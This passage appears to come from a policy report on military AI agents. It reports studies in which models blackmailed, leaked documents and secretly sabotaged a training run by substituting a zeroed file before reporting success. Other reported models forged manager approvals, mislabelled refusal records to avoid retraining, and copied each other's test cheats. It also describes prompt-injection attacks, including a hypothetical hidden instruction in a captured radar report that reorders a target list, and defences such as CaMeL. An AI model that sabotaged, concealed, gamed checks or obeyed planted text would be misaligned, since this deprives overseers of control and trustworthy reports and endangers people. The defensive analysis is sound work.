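The researchers also tested the two pressures, replacement and conflicting goals, separately. Models still used blackmail when their replacement would have the same goals. In another scenario, nobody threatened to replace the model, but its employer had changed direction and an outsider who shared the model's assigned goal asked for confidential documents. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or more for GPT-4.1 and several others. VentureBeat reported that the employer in these tests was a military contractor and the documents were defence blueprints. When the researchers removed both pressures, the only misconduct was one leak in 100 runs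 of Llama 4 Maverick. This comparison is better evidence of what caused the misconduct than the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with falling oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on agents that cover up crimes, describes this as failing to report an emergency. But according to Salib, an automated system had already raised the alert and the agent had to cancel it, which is closer to misusing an override than to staying silent.

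Instructing the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate it, according to VentureBeat. When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the scenario was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests. Claude classified the runs itself, so these figures do not prove that its belief about the scenario caused the difference.

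### How 2026 models score

Newer models do much better on the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios and found no harmful actions in any of 16 test conditions. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, because developers and their models may have seen the published ones.

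A model may also score zero because it recognizes the test or was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios because the model had often stated that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic had also trained that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

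In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to a training run and its project lead overrules it. In another, a company founder asks for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, managers dismiss an agent's evidence that a published safety result is wrong. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which a model showed each behavior.

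| Model | Secretly sabotaged the training run | Interfered without permission, but said so | Altered records to hide the payment | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

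A model's result in one scenario does not reliably predict its result in another. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the training run but almost always helped to hide the payment. No misbehavior in 20 runs is weak reassurance. The researchers adjusted the scenarios while testing them on particular models, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

The sabotage was the most deceptive of these failures. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini replaced a file that the training job needed with one full of zeros, so the job finished normally but changed nothing. Gemini then reported success and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked whether the job had used the approved files.

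In the fraud scenario, the agent did what its user wanted, so the case was misuse rather than misalignment. An officer who wanted to conceal a mistaken strike might similarly ask an agent to alter the targeting file. Some GPT-5.5 agents made the opposite error. When they discovered the fraud, they warned the investors from the founder's laptop, in one case after he had told the agent to stop acting. Under the rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models, an agent should openly refuse instead. That is also the right standard for a military agent, which should neither falsify a record on request nor act without authorization.

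### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of those tests involved a single agent, whereas military plans call for many agents working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether one agent's cheating affects the others. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade code that merely tricked the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

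When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone could see a teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

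Agents can learn how to pass a test even from a rejected cheat, and many cheated after seeing one that had been caught. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats cheated anyway.

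Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

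The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so choosing a particular vendor doesn't guarantee good behavior. Every task was a programming problem with a fault that Vaid had chosen, and in most experiments Vaid also planted the first cheat. The study therefore shows how cheating spreads, but not how often it would start in a real headquarters.

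In a military version, 20 agents might prepare target files while a program rejects any file without an image from the past month. One agent could put today's date on an old photograph, perhaps of a building that has since become a school, and the program would accept the file. If the other agents reacted as Vaid's did, most of those that saw this would also falsify dates, and a commander would receive files that all looked current.

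Vaid's results suggest keeping a complete record of any cheat for investigators but hiding it from the other agents. Restarting the agents may also help. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat.

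### The model that OpenAI shelved

Developers sometimes find such faults before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had found high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its own actions.

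A military agent needs to do well on both, because commanders often rely on an agent's own reports to learn whether it stayed within its scope. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in cybersecurity and computer use, so a buyer who looked only at its skills would have had good reason to want it.

The decision shows that a developer's tests can stop a faulty model, but also that a newer model can be less trustworthy than the one it replaces. This is a risk for the Pentagon's plan to adopt new models within 30 days.

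### The argument about weapons

The case for worrying about armed agents has four premises:

1. Language models sometimes act harmfully when their goal conflicts with their orders or with the interests of the people they work for.
2. Armed forces build agents on these models.
3. Military work contains conflicts of this kind.
4. Access to weapons makes the resulting harm worse.

If all four are true, some armed agents will sometimes cause serious harm that nobody ordered, unless something outside the model stops them. The argument does not establish how often this would happen. Being too determined to finish its task is enough to make an agent cause such harm, even if it doesn't hate its operators or want to survive.

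### Contrived scenarios and test awareness

The first premise is based on measurements, but critics can fairly object that the researchers rigged the situation. Anthropic itself called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived" and said it had forced models to choose between failure and harm. The emails about colleagues who had failed to persuade Kyle made blackmail look like the only option left. Real agents usually have other choices, so the result does not imply that 96% of them would blackmail their managers.

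But the premise is only that agents sometimes misbehave, and the evidence for that no longer depends on the Kyle scenario. The agents in the 2026 scenarios could object and then refuse, yet some chose sabotage. The real incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence because nobody designed them to produce misconduct. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in those cases, not self-preservation, so they support the worry that agents will pursue a mission too hard more than the worry that they will resist being switched off.

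Another objection is that models recognise the tests, so their behaviour in them reveals little about real deployments. This is a good reason to distrust the exact rates, but the error could go either way, as it could in the simulated cyber incidents. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour evidently depended on recognising the test, though 7% is far below the 2025 rates.

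Evidence for the opposite effect, that suspecting a test makes a model behave worse, is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model in the sabotage scenario, in 12 of 20 runs, and it also sabotaged the most. It secretly sabotaged the training run in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but that difference is too small to show that its suspicion mattered. A military tester can reduce the uncertainty by taking scenarios from real mission logs, but can't remove it.

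### Retraining for military use

The second premise is publicly known to hold for Maven, whose language-model functions ran on Claude, but its status is unknown for some other systems. Army Cyber Command has avoided commercial frontier models, and the Army has not named the model behind ECHOTRIBBLE.

Even an armed force that starts with a commercial model could retrain it until it obeys. Anthropic's experience suggests that retraining can work. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered tool use. In their tests, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of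 conversations, in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas, lowered it equally well and improved behaviour more broadly.

An armed force could use the same methods, but it would also need a model that refuses less, uses unfamiliar tools and perhaps has a different name, and these changes might make the methods less effective. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in one sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that a new name partly detaches the model from the character its safety training created. This result comes from an older model and may not hold for current ones. There appears to be no public evidence on how military retraining affects misalignment, so any view on whether it would help or hurt rests on judgment.

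Retraining also makes testing harder. If developers train a model on scenarios that resemble the test, its score improves whether or not its behaviour improves elsewhere, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. The people who test a retrained military model should write their own scenarios and keep them secret from the people who train it.

### Conflicts in military work

The third premise rests on judgment, because nobody has published a count of how often military agents face such conflicts. But examples are easy to think of. An agent might have orders to find missile launchers before dawn when the best place to look is across a border it is forbidden to cross. A new commander might cancel a mission that the agent has spent three days preparing. A targeting agent could have to produce 50 files by noon when ten of them lack recent imagery.

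Military orders can settle many of these conflicts in advance. Rules of engagement take priority over completing a mission, and soldiers train for cases where the two conflict. The models in the 2025 study had a goal but no instruction on how to rank it against other concerns, so a well-written order should make misconduct less likely. However, the blackmail rate in that study was still 37% with explicit prohibitions, and no order can cover everything that happens in a war.

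Military settings may also give agents a ready justification for misconduct. In the espionage scenario, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that a "higher national security imperative" justified breaking its employer's confidentiality. That argument is unusual in most offices, but an agent in a military headquarters would encounter it every day. In simulated nuclear crises, the scenario's stakes and deadlines could also change the models' choices sharply.

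Armed forces could replace some of this judgment with data by recording, during exercises, every time an agent's task conflicted with one of its limits and what the agent did next. Even a few hundred such cases would be more informative than further runs of the blackmail test.

### What weapons and supervision change

The fourth premise is mostly common sense. Misalignment that leads an email agent to ruin someone's marriage can lead an agent that directs drones to kill people. Better alignment does not necessarily offset this greater potential for harm. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company's view that the model was its best-aligned to date but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Although the model misbehaved less often, it could do more damage when it did.

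The added harm from giving an agent weapons depends on what it can do with them. An agent that can only recommend targets needs a person to act on its advice, and one that can only move drones cannot fire their missiles. The server-room agent was dangerous because it had a tool meant for drills that also worked in a real emergency. Designers could have avoided the problem by leaving that tool with a person.

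Defenders of military agents reply that people will supervise them, whereas nobody supervised the agents in the experiments. Benjamin Wright, one of the 2025 study's researchers, told VentureBeat that human review and automated monitoring were "well placed to prevent these harms". He is probably right about much of the misconduct in that study, since a person who had to approve each outgoing email would have noticed a blackmail threat.

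Supervision works less well when agents hide what they have done. A hypothetical armed force has 500 agents, each of which faces one serious conflict a week and acts harmfully in one conflict out of 1,000, for a total of 26 harmful acts a year. Supervisors who stop nine out of ten of these acts would let through two or three. If the agents conceal half of their harmful acts, and supervisors stop nine out of ten of the rest, about 14 would get through.

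The 2026 scenarios include concealment and forged approval. In one, Gemini, working as a cybersecurity agent, learned that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It installed security procedures without authorisation, falsely listed a manager as the approver and deleted files. A supervisor who read only the approval record would have seen nothing wrong. The system that stores approvals therefore has to check that each one came from a person and prevent the agent from adding or changing records.

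A force also cannot safely leave the supervision to another model. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction, often over mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of answers. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. Four models from other companies were wrong between 1% and 14% of the time under the first prompt, but the researchers had picked cases that Claude models tend to care about, so cases on other subjects might reveal similar behavior in those four models.

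Stricter labelling rules cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A refusal shows a supervisor that a person needs to look at the case, but a confident wrong label does not. Military work involves many subjects on which a model might object to the consequences of telling the truth, so people need to check a random sample of whatever a model reviewer has passed.

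## Hostile text that redirects an agent

An enemy can also turn an organisation's own AI against it, whereas the models in the misalignment experiments went wrong without an enemy's help. In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to break into two engineers' computers, and went on to steal about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the company, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

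### What the Binance thieves did with the AI tool

The thieves spent months getting to the right computers. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and installed a doctored copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the thieves had learned who worked on the wallets. In September they posed as recruiters, interviewed a second engineer and assigned a coding exercise that contained malicious software.

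*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that on 20 October the thieves used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool. They used the tool to break into the machines of the wallet engineer from June and a third colleague. The wallet engineer's machine held a stored credential for deploying software, which the thieves used nine days later to run the script that began emptying the wallets. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reported that transfers continued for nearly four hours and that Binance froze about $2.85 billion.

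The AI tool therefore mattered because it linked a computer the thieves controlled to the one with the credential they needed. It was probably replaceable, since an advertisement had been enough to get into the same engineer's previous machine. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, thinks the tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, and said "None of it required a model." Segal's company sells software that monitors video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but Binance's timeline supports him. Greig quotes a co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic as saying that even the laundering, which moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation under human oversight.

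Binance's account suggests that the thieves used stolen access rather than prompt injection. They reached the tool from an employee's computer, and nobody has described any planted text. But Binance has not explained how the tool let them into other people's machines. It has also added to its account since its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, which mentioned an engineer's laptop but no AI tool. The thieves destroyed traces as they went, so investigators may never recover the full sequence of events.

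Better protection of laptops and passwords would help against an intruder who uses stolen access to give orders through an authorised account, but it would not stop prompt injection, which requires no account, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Restricting what the tool can reach limits the damage in both cases. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

### Why a model confuses data with orders

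Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so attackers typed commands into boxes meant for a name or a date. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. They fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent of that fix. A model receives its orders and retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it predicts each next token (a short piece of text) from everything before it. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model to give its orders priority over anything inside the marks. The model then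 usually behaves as they want, but this learned tendency is less reliable than the rule the database follows.

His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The applicant can do this without any access to that software. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has powers that the attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow. The Army has the same worry about the agents that defend its networks.

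### A planted report and a changed target list

A company can reduce the danger by letting its AI agents read only sources it trusts, but an intelligence service has to read what the enemy wrote. Its AI agents have to process captured documents, intercepted messages and websites that the enemy controls, and the enemy can often guess which of these the service will collect.

Suppose an army expects to lose a command post and leaves behind a tablet containing 4,000 ordinary files. One file, a maintenance report on an air-defence radar, contains instructions in white text on a white background for automated readers to treat the radar as broken and dismiss any evidence that it works. Opposing soldiers find the tablet and upload its contents.

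A subagent translates and summarises the files. It follows the added text and reports in its summary that the radar is out of service and that recent images of it show a decoy. A second agent merges this summary with the night's other reports. It never opens the original file, and the summary comes from another part of its own system, so it has little reason to be suspicious. It moves the radar from third place on the target list to 58th and stores a note that images of the site are unreliable. In the morning the commander receives the top 20 targets. All of them are genuine, so the lawyers who review the list find nothing wrong, and the radar is still working when aircraft fly within its range.

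An enemy could also try to get a target added, such as a school in its opponent's path that would cause a scandal if bombed. That would be worse for civilians but easier to catch, because people review the targets they receive and seldom check the ones software has left out. There appears to be no public case of an enemy redirecting a military agent in either way.

### False information and instructions

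Armies planted false documents long before they had software to read them. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as an officer, gave it misleading letters and let it drift ashore in Spain. The letters were believable enough to help persuade German commanders that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia, when the real target was Sicily.

If the report on the tablet had only claimed that the radar was broken, it would have been the same kind of deception. It might have fooled an analyst as easily as an agent, and the usual remedy for both would be to look for independent evidence, such as a drone image of the radar turning.

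An analyst who noticed the hidden text would find it bizarre and distrust the whole tablet. An agent may obey it, and then the drone image no longer corrects the mistake, because the text also includes instructions for handling contrary evidence. A false report about a radar changes only what the agent believes about that radar, but an instruction can direct the agent to use any tool it has, including one that sends files or deletes records.

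The agent can't guard against hostile text by ignoring everything that looks like an order, because captured papers are full of real orders to the enemy's soldiers. An analyst would want to know about an order to move a missile battery to a bridge, so the agent has to report it without following it. People do this easily, and models do it most of the time.

### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the largest early measurements, which come from a public contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Direct attacks, in which the contestant wrote to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, while indirect attacks, which used third-party material, succeeded 27.1% of the time. Indirect attacks that aimed at a forbidden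 action, rather than a leak or forbidden content, succeeded 36.8% of the time. On a selected subset of the attacks, success rates approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

Newer figures are much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect attempts against 13 models. The models worked as programming agents, used a computer screen or called tools, and an attack had to redirect the agent without the user noticing. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

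The difference between the contests probably reflects real progress, but it isn't a reliable measure of that progress because the scenarios and the definition of success had changed. Both models date from 2025, so the best current rates may be lower still. The two models' rates differed 17-fold, so a buyer's choice of model also makes a large difference.

An enemy would be more dangerous if it could test its attacks first. Anyone can rent a commercial model and try thousands of texts on it before planting one, and the defender will see none of the failures. A force can make this harder by keeping its model secret, as the Army has with ECHOTRIBBLE, but it is unclear how much secrecy helps. Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on models that were not part of it, while 95 attacks released by He and Zharmagambetov worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, but on none of the closed models.

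Added defences often perform worse than their inventors report, because the inventors test them against existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead let attackers adapt to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests, but most failed more than 90% of the time in this study. The study included a contest for human attackers, with five defences, ten models and a top prize of $8,000. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. An intelligence service trying to protect a radar could spend far more than $8,000 on an attack.

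### Why a rare success still matters

A failure rate of 0.5% may be acceptable for software that sorts a company's email. A hostile state can keep trying, and it may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has the same independent chance of working, the chance of at least one success rises quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
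| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that ignores a text once will probably ignore identical copies of it. The enemy therefore needs a thousand different texts. The contest rates also average over skilled and unskilled attackers, so a specialist team might do much better than 0.5%.

The defender has some advantages. An enemy who plants a tablet rarely finds out whether the agent read the file, and every failed attempt leaves evidence. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their methods on the system they are attacking, so a log of failed tool calls can expose them early. For an intelligence service, a captured file with text addressed to software also shows that the enemy knows or suspects that agents read its papers, and it is a reason to quarantine everything else from the same source.

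Hostile text that works on one agent will probably work on every copy of it, whereas human analysts differ from one another. For ordinary errors, it is fair to compare agents with people, who also make mistakes. An analyst who reads 4,000 files overnight might miss more than an agent does.

### Whether anyone can fix it

David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He expects training, marking and detection to make attacks harder, but warns against any product that claims to stop them. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a text in endless ways. He concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of a language model.

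His argument depends on how current models work, so it might not hold for a different kind of model. The lower rates of 2026 are consistent with it, because he accepts that developers can reduce the risk and doubts only that they can eliminate it. For a target list, designers should therefore assume that some hostile text will get through and decide in advance what it will be able to do.

### Separating the reader from the power to act

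David C recommends safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do. Among the first major designs of this kind he cites the work of Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who presented a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent between two models and a conventional program:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
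2. A reading model opens the untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return values that the program asked for, such as a date or a position.
3. The conventional program runs the plan and labels every value with its source. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against a policy and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

An analyst might ask for the name, position and condition of every radar in the captured tablet's files. The planning model writes the steps without seeing the files, and the reading model fills in a table. A policy prevents any value from captured material from moving a target without an officer's approval. The text in the maintenance report then can't reorder the target list, store a note or affect what the system does with the drone image.

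The hostile text can still make the reading model enter "out of service" in the table. CaMeL does not prevent this, but it limits the hostile instruction to producing a false report, which intelligence staff have long experience handling. The officer can see from the label that the claim comes from one captured file, and the drone image contradicts it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with planted attacks. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. If the same gap held in a headquarters that gave its agents 1,000 jobs a day, people would have to do about 70 more of them. The extra work seems worthwhile to protect a target list, though perhaps not a leave roster.

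CaMeL would probably reduce an agent's performance more in intelligence work. It makes its plan before anyone reads the documents, but a good analyst decides what to do next from what she has just read. If a file mentions an unknown fuel depot, she searches for the depot. CaMeL's planning model never receives the file, so it can't follow that lead unless its plan already allowed for such a search. A person could approve each new search, which would be slower but would keep a captured document from directing the investigation. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this performance loss on real intelligence tasks.

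### Limiting which powers one agent combines

A simpler approach is to limit which capabilities an agent can combine. In October 2025 Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it has access to sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent with all three could read a hostile instruction, find a secret and send it to the enemy.

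David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For a captured document, that person is the enemy, who should have no privileges. Meta's rule allows an assistant that can't send or change anything to read captured files alongside secret plans, but the stricter rule does not. The stricter rule is safer here because the assistant's answers still influence the officer who reads them. Such an assistant might also carry secrets from one classification level to another.

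Both rules are easy to break by accident when agents pass text to one another. In the tablet example, the agent that kept the target list never opened a captured file, so it appeared to read only internal reports. But the summary it received was derived from the enemy's text and still contained the enemy's instruction. Designers therefore have to treat anything derived from untrusted text as untrusted, however many agents have handled it. The list-keeping agent should receive fixed fields, or a report that a person has checked.

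Checking takes much less staff time if officers check only the summaries that would change a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tablet yields 600 summaries and each takes two minutes to compare with its source. Checking all of them would take 20 hours. If only 30 would move a target up or down the list, an officer could check those in an hour.

Conventional code can also prevent any single source from lowering a target's priority on its own, and can produce a daily list of every target that has dropped, with the evidence for each. An officer who saw that the radar had fallen from third place to 58th because of one captured file would have good reason to look at the drone image.

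## Agents on classified networks

An intelligence service would normally read a captured tablet on a classified network, which a government keeps separate from the internet because it holds secrets. An agent on such a network can also reveal a secret to someone who is not cleared to know it. This can happen without an enemy's help, because agents routinely use what they read in one document to write another.

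### How frontier models got there

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by Impact Level (IL), according to how sensitive their data is.

| Level | Data | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, through the GenAI.mil portal |
| IL6 | Secret | Eight companies have agreements to supply AI |
| IL7, a semi-official term | The most highly classified | The same eight companies |

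The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than three million. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the portal in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but it went live only on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By September, the portal had drawn more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

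The agreements for secret and higher networks came on 1 May 2026. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and allows "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies were still settling their contracts and that the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available.

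Anthropic was missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon, although Claude was already running on classified networks through Maven. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was defending his own decision and gave no measurements.

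After such a switch, testers have to recheck every agent built on the old model, but permissions enforced by the file system work the same way with any model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that rarely refuses can't be counted on to reject an improper request for a secret, which gives the Pentagon a further reason to rely on permissions.

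### Whether the models act or only answer

The Department of War said in May that GenAI.mil's users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, gives a total of more than half a million, including 40,000 in the first week after Google's agent-building tool became available. But in September an official told Vincent, "I can't build agents", and complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and had no interface for other software to call. A photograph with the same article shows sailors learning to build agents in July.

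These accounts are compatible if most of the half a million agents answer questions in a chat window, using saved instructions and documents. Those agents would be decision support, with few tools or none. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much software is acting on military systems.

Less is public about the classified networks. The May announcement describes "data synthesis" and help with decisions, which suggests that the AI gives advice, but Agent Network's agents also search intelligence systems without waiting for a request. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full contract terms, and asked how the Pentagon uses AI in choosing targets and how it checks the results. She wrote that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its tests and safeguards. There appears to be no public answer, and no public list of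 the tools that agents on these networks can call.

### The rules for reading and writing

Data moves between networks of different classification levels through equipment such as data diodes and guards. A data diode is a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Militaries use diodes to copy data up to a more secret network without any path back. A guard is a computer that can pass messages down as well as up. It checks each message's format, label and wording, and it blocks doubtful messages or holds them for a person to review.

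In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the classic rules for what information may cross between classification levels, working at the research organisation MITRE for the US Air Force. In their terms, a subject, *s*, is a running program or a user's session, an object, *o*, is a file or message, and *L* is the level of either.

- Reading: *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*). A subject may read at or below its own level.
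- Writing: *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≥ *L*(*s*). A subject may write at or above its own level.

Suppose a program *s* reads a file *o*₁ and then writes a file *o*₂. The two rules give *L*(*o*₁) ≤ *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*o*₂), so the second file is at least as secret as the first. The same holds however many programs pass the information along.

Secrets also belong to compartments, such as satellite imagery or the identities of spies. A full label has a level and a set of compartments. One label ranks at or above another only if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. An agent cleared for top secret imagery still can't read a secret file about a spy.

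If the writing rule applied to people, a general with a top secret clearance couldn't write unclassified letters. Bell and LaPadula trusted people to keep secrets out of their letters, but applied the rule to programs because they could contain hidden code that copied whatever the general opened. An AI agent can remember and rephrase a secret as a person can, but a government can't vet or punish it like a person, so it makes sense to hold it to the rule for programs.

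### A secret report and an unclassified order

Suppose a secret report warns that the enemy will fire missiles at a port at 04:00 on Thursday. A civilian trucking company is due to collect cargo there that morning. An agent working at the secret level has to change the schedule.

| Step | Agent's level | File's level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trucking schedule | Secret | Unclassified | Allowed |
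| Read the missile report | Secret | Secret | Allowed |
| Save a draft order on the secret network | Secret | Secret | Allowed |
| Send the order to the company | Secret | Unclassified | Blocked |

The draft tells the drivers to collect the cargo by 20:00 on Wednesday. It doesn't mention missiles, so a guard that searches for sensitive words would probably let it through. But the new time came from the report. If the enemy has an informant at the company and every contractor suddenly leaves the port on Wednesday night, the enemy may realise that someone gave away the plan and start looking for the source.

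A cleared officer therefore has to decide whether to release the order, and she can't do that from its text alone. She also needs a list of the sources the agent used. The orchestrator should record this list automatically, because the agent might leave a source out.

Letting an agent read at the secret level and then drop to unclassified to write defeats the writing rule unless the agent loses everything it read. Agents have an advantage here over analysts, who can't forget the missile report, because the orchestrator can delete an agent's working text and start a new session that has never contained the report.

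### How secrets leak downwards

Deleting the working text does not help if the agent has also saved a note. For example, the agent might save "Avoid the port after Wednesday" to a memory store shared by sessions at every classification level, then read it in an unclassified session the next day and tell a driver. Each level therefore needs its own instance of the agent with its own memory. The instances can use identical copies of a model unless developers have trained one copy on secret files. That copy has to stay at the files' classification level because a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

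A subagent might summarize a secret report and three unclassified ones in a single paragraph without classification labels. The agent that receives the paragraph then can't tell which sentences came from the secret report. The safe rule is to give the whole paragraph the highest classification among its sources.

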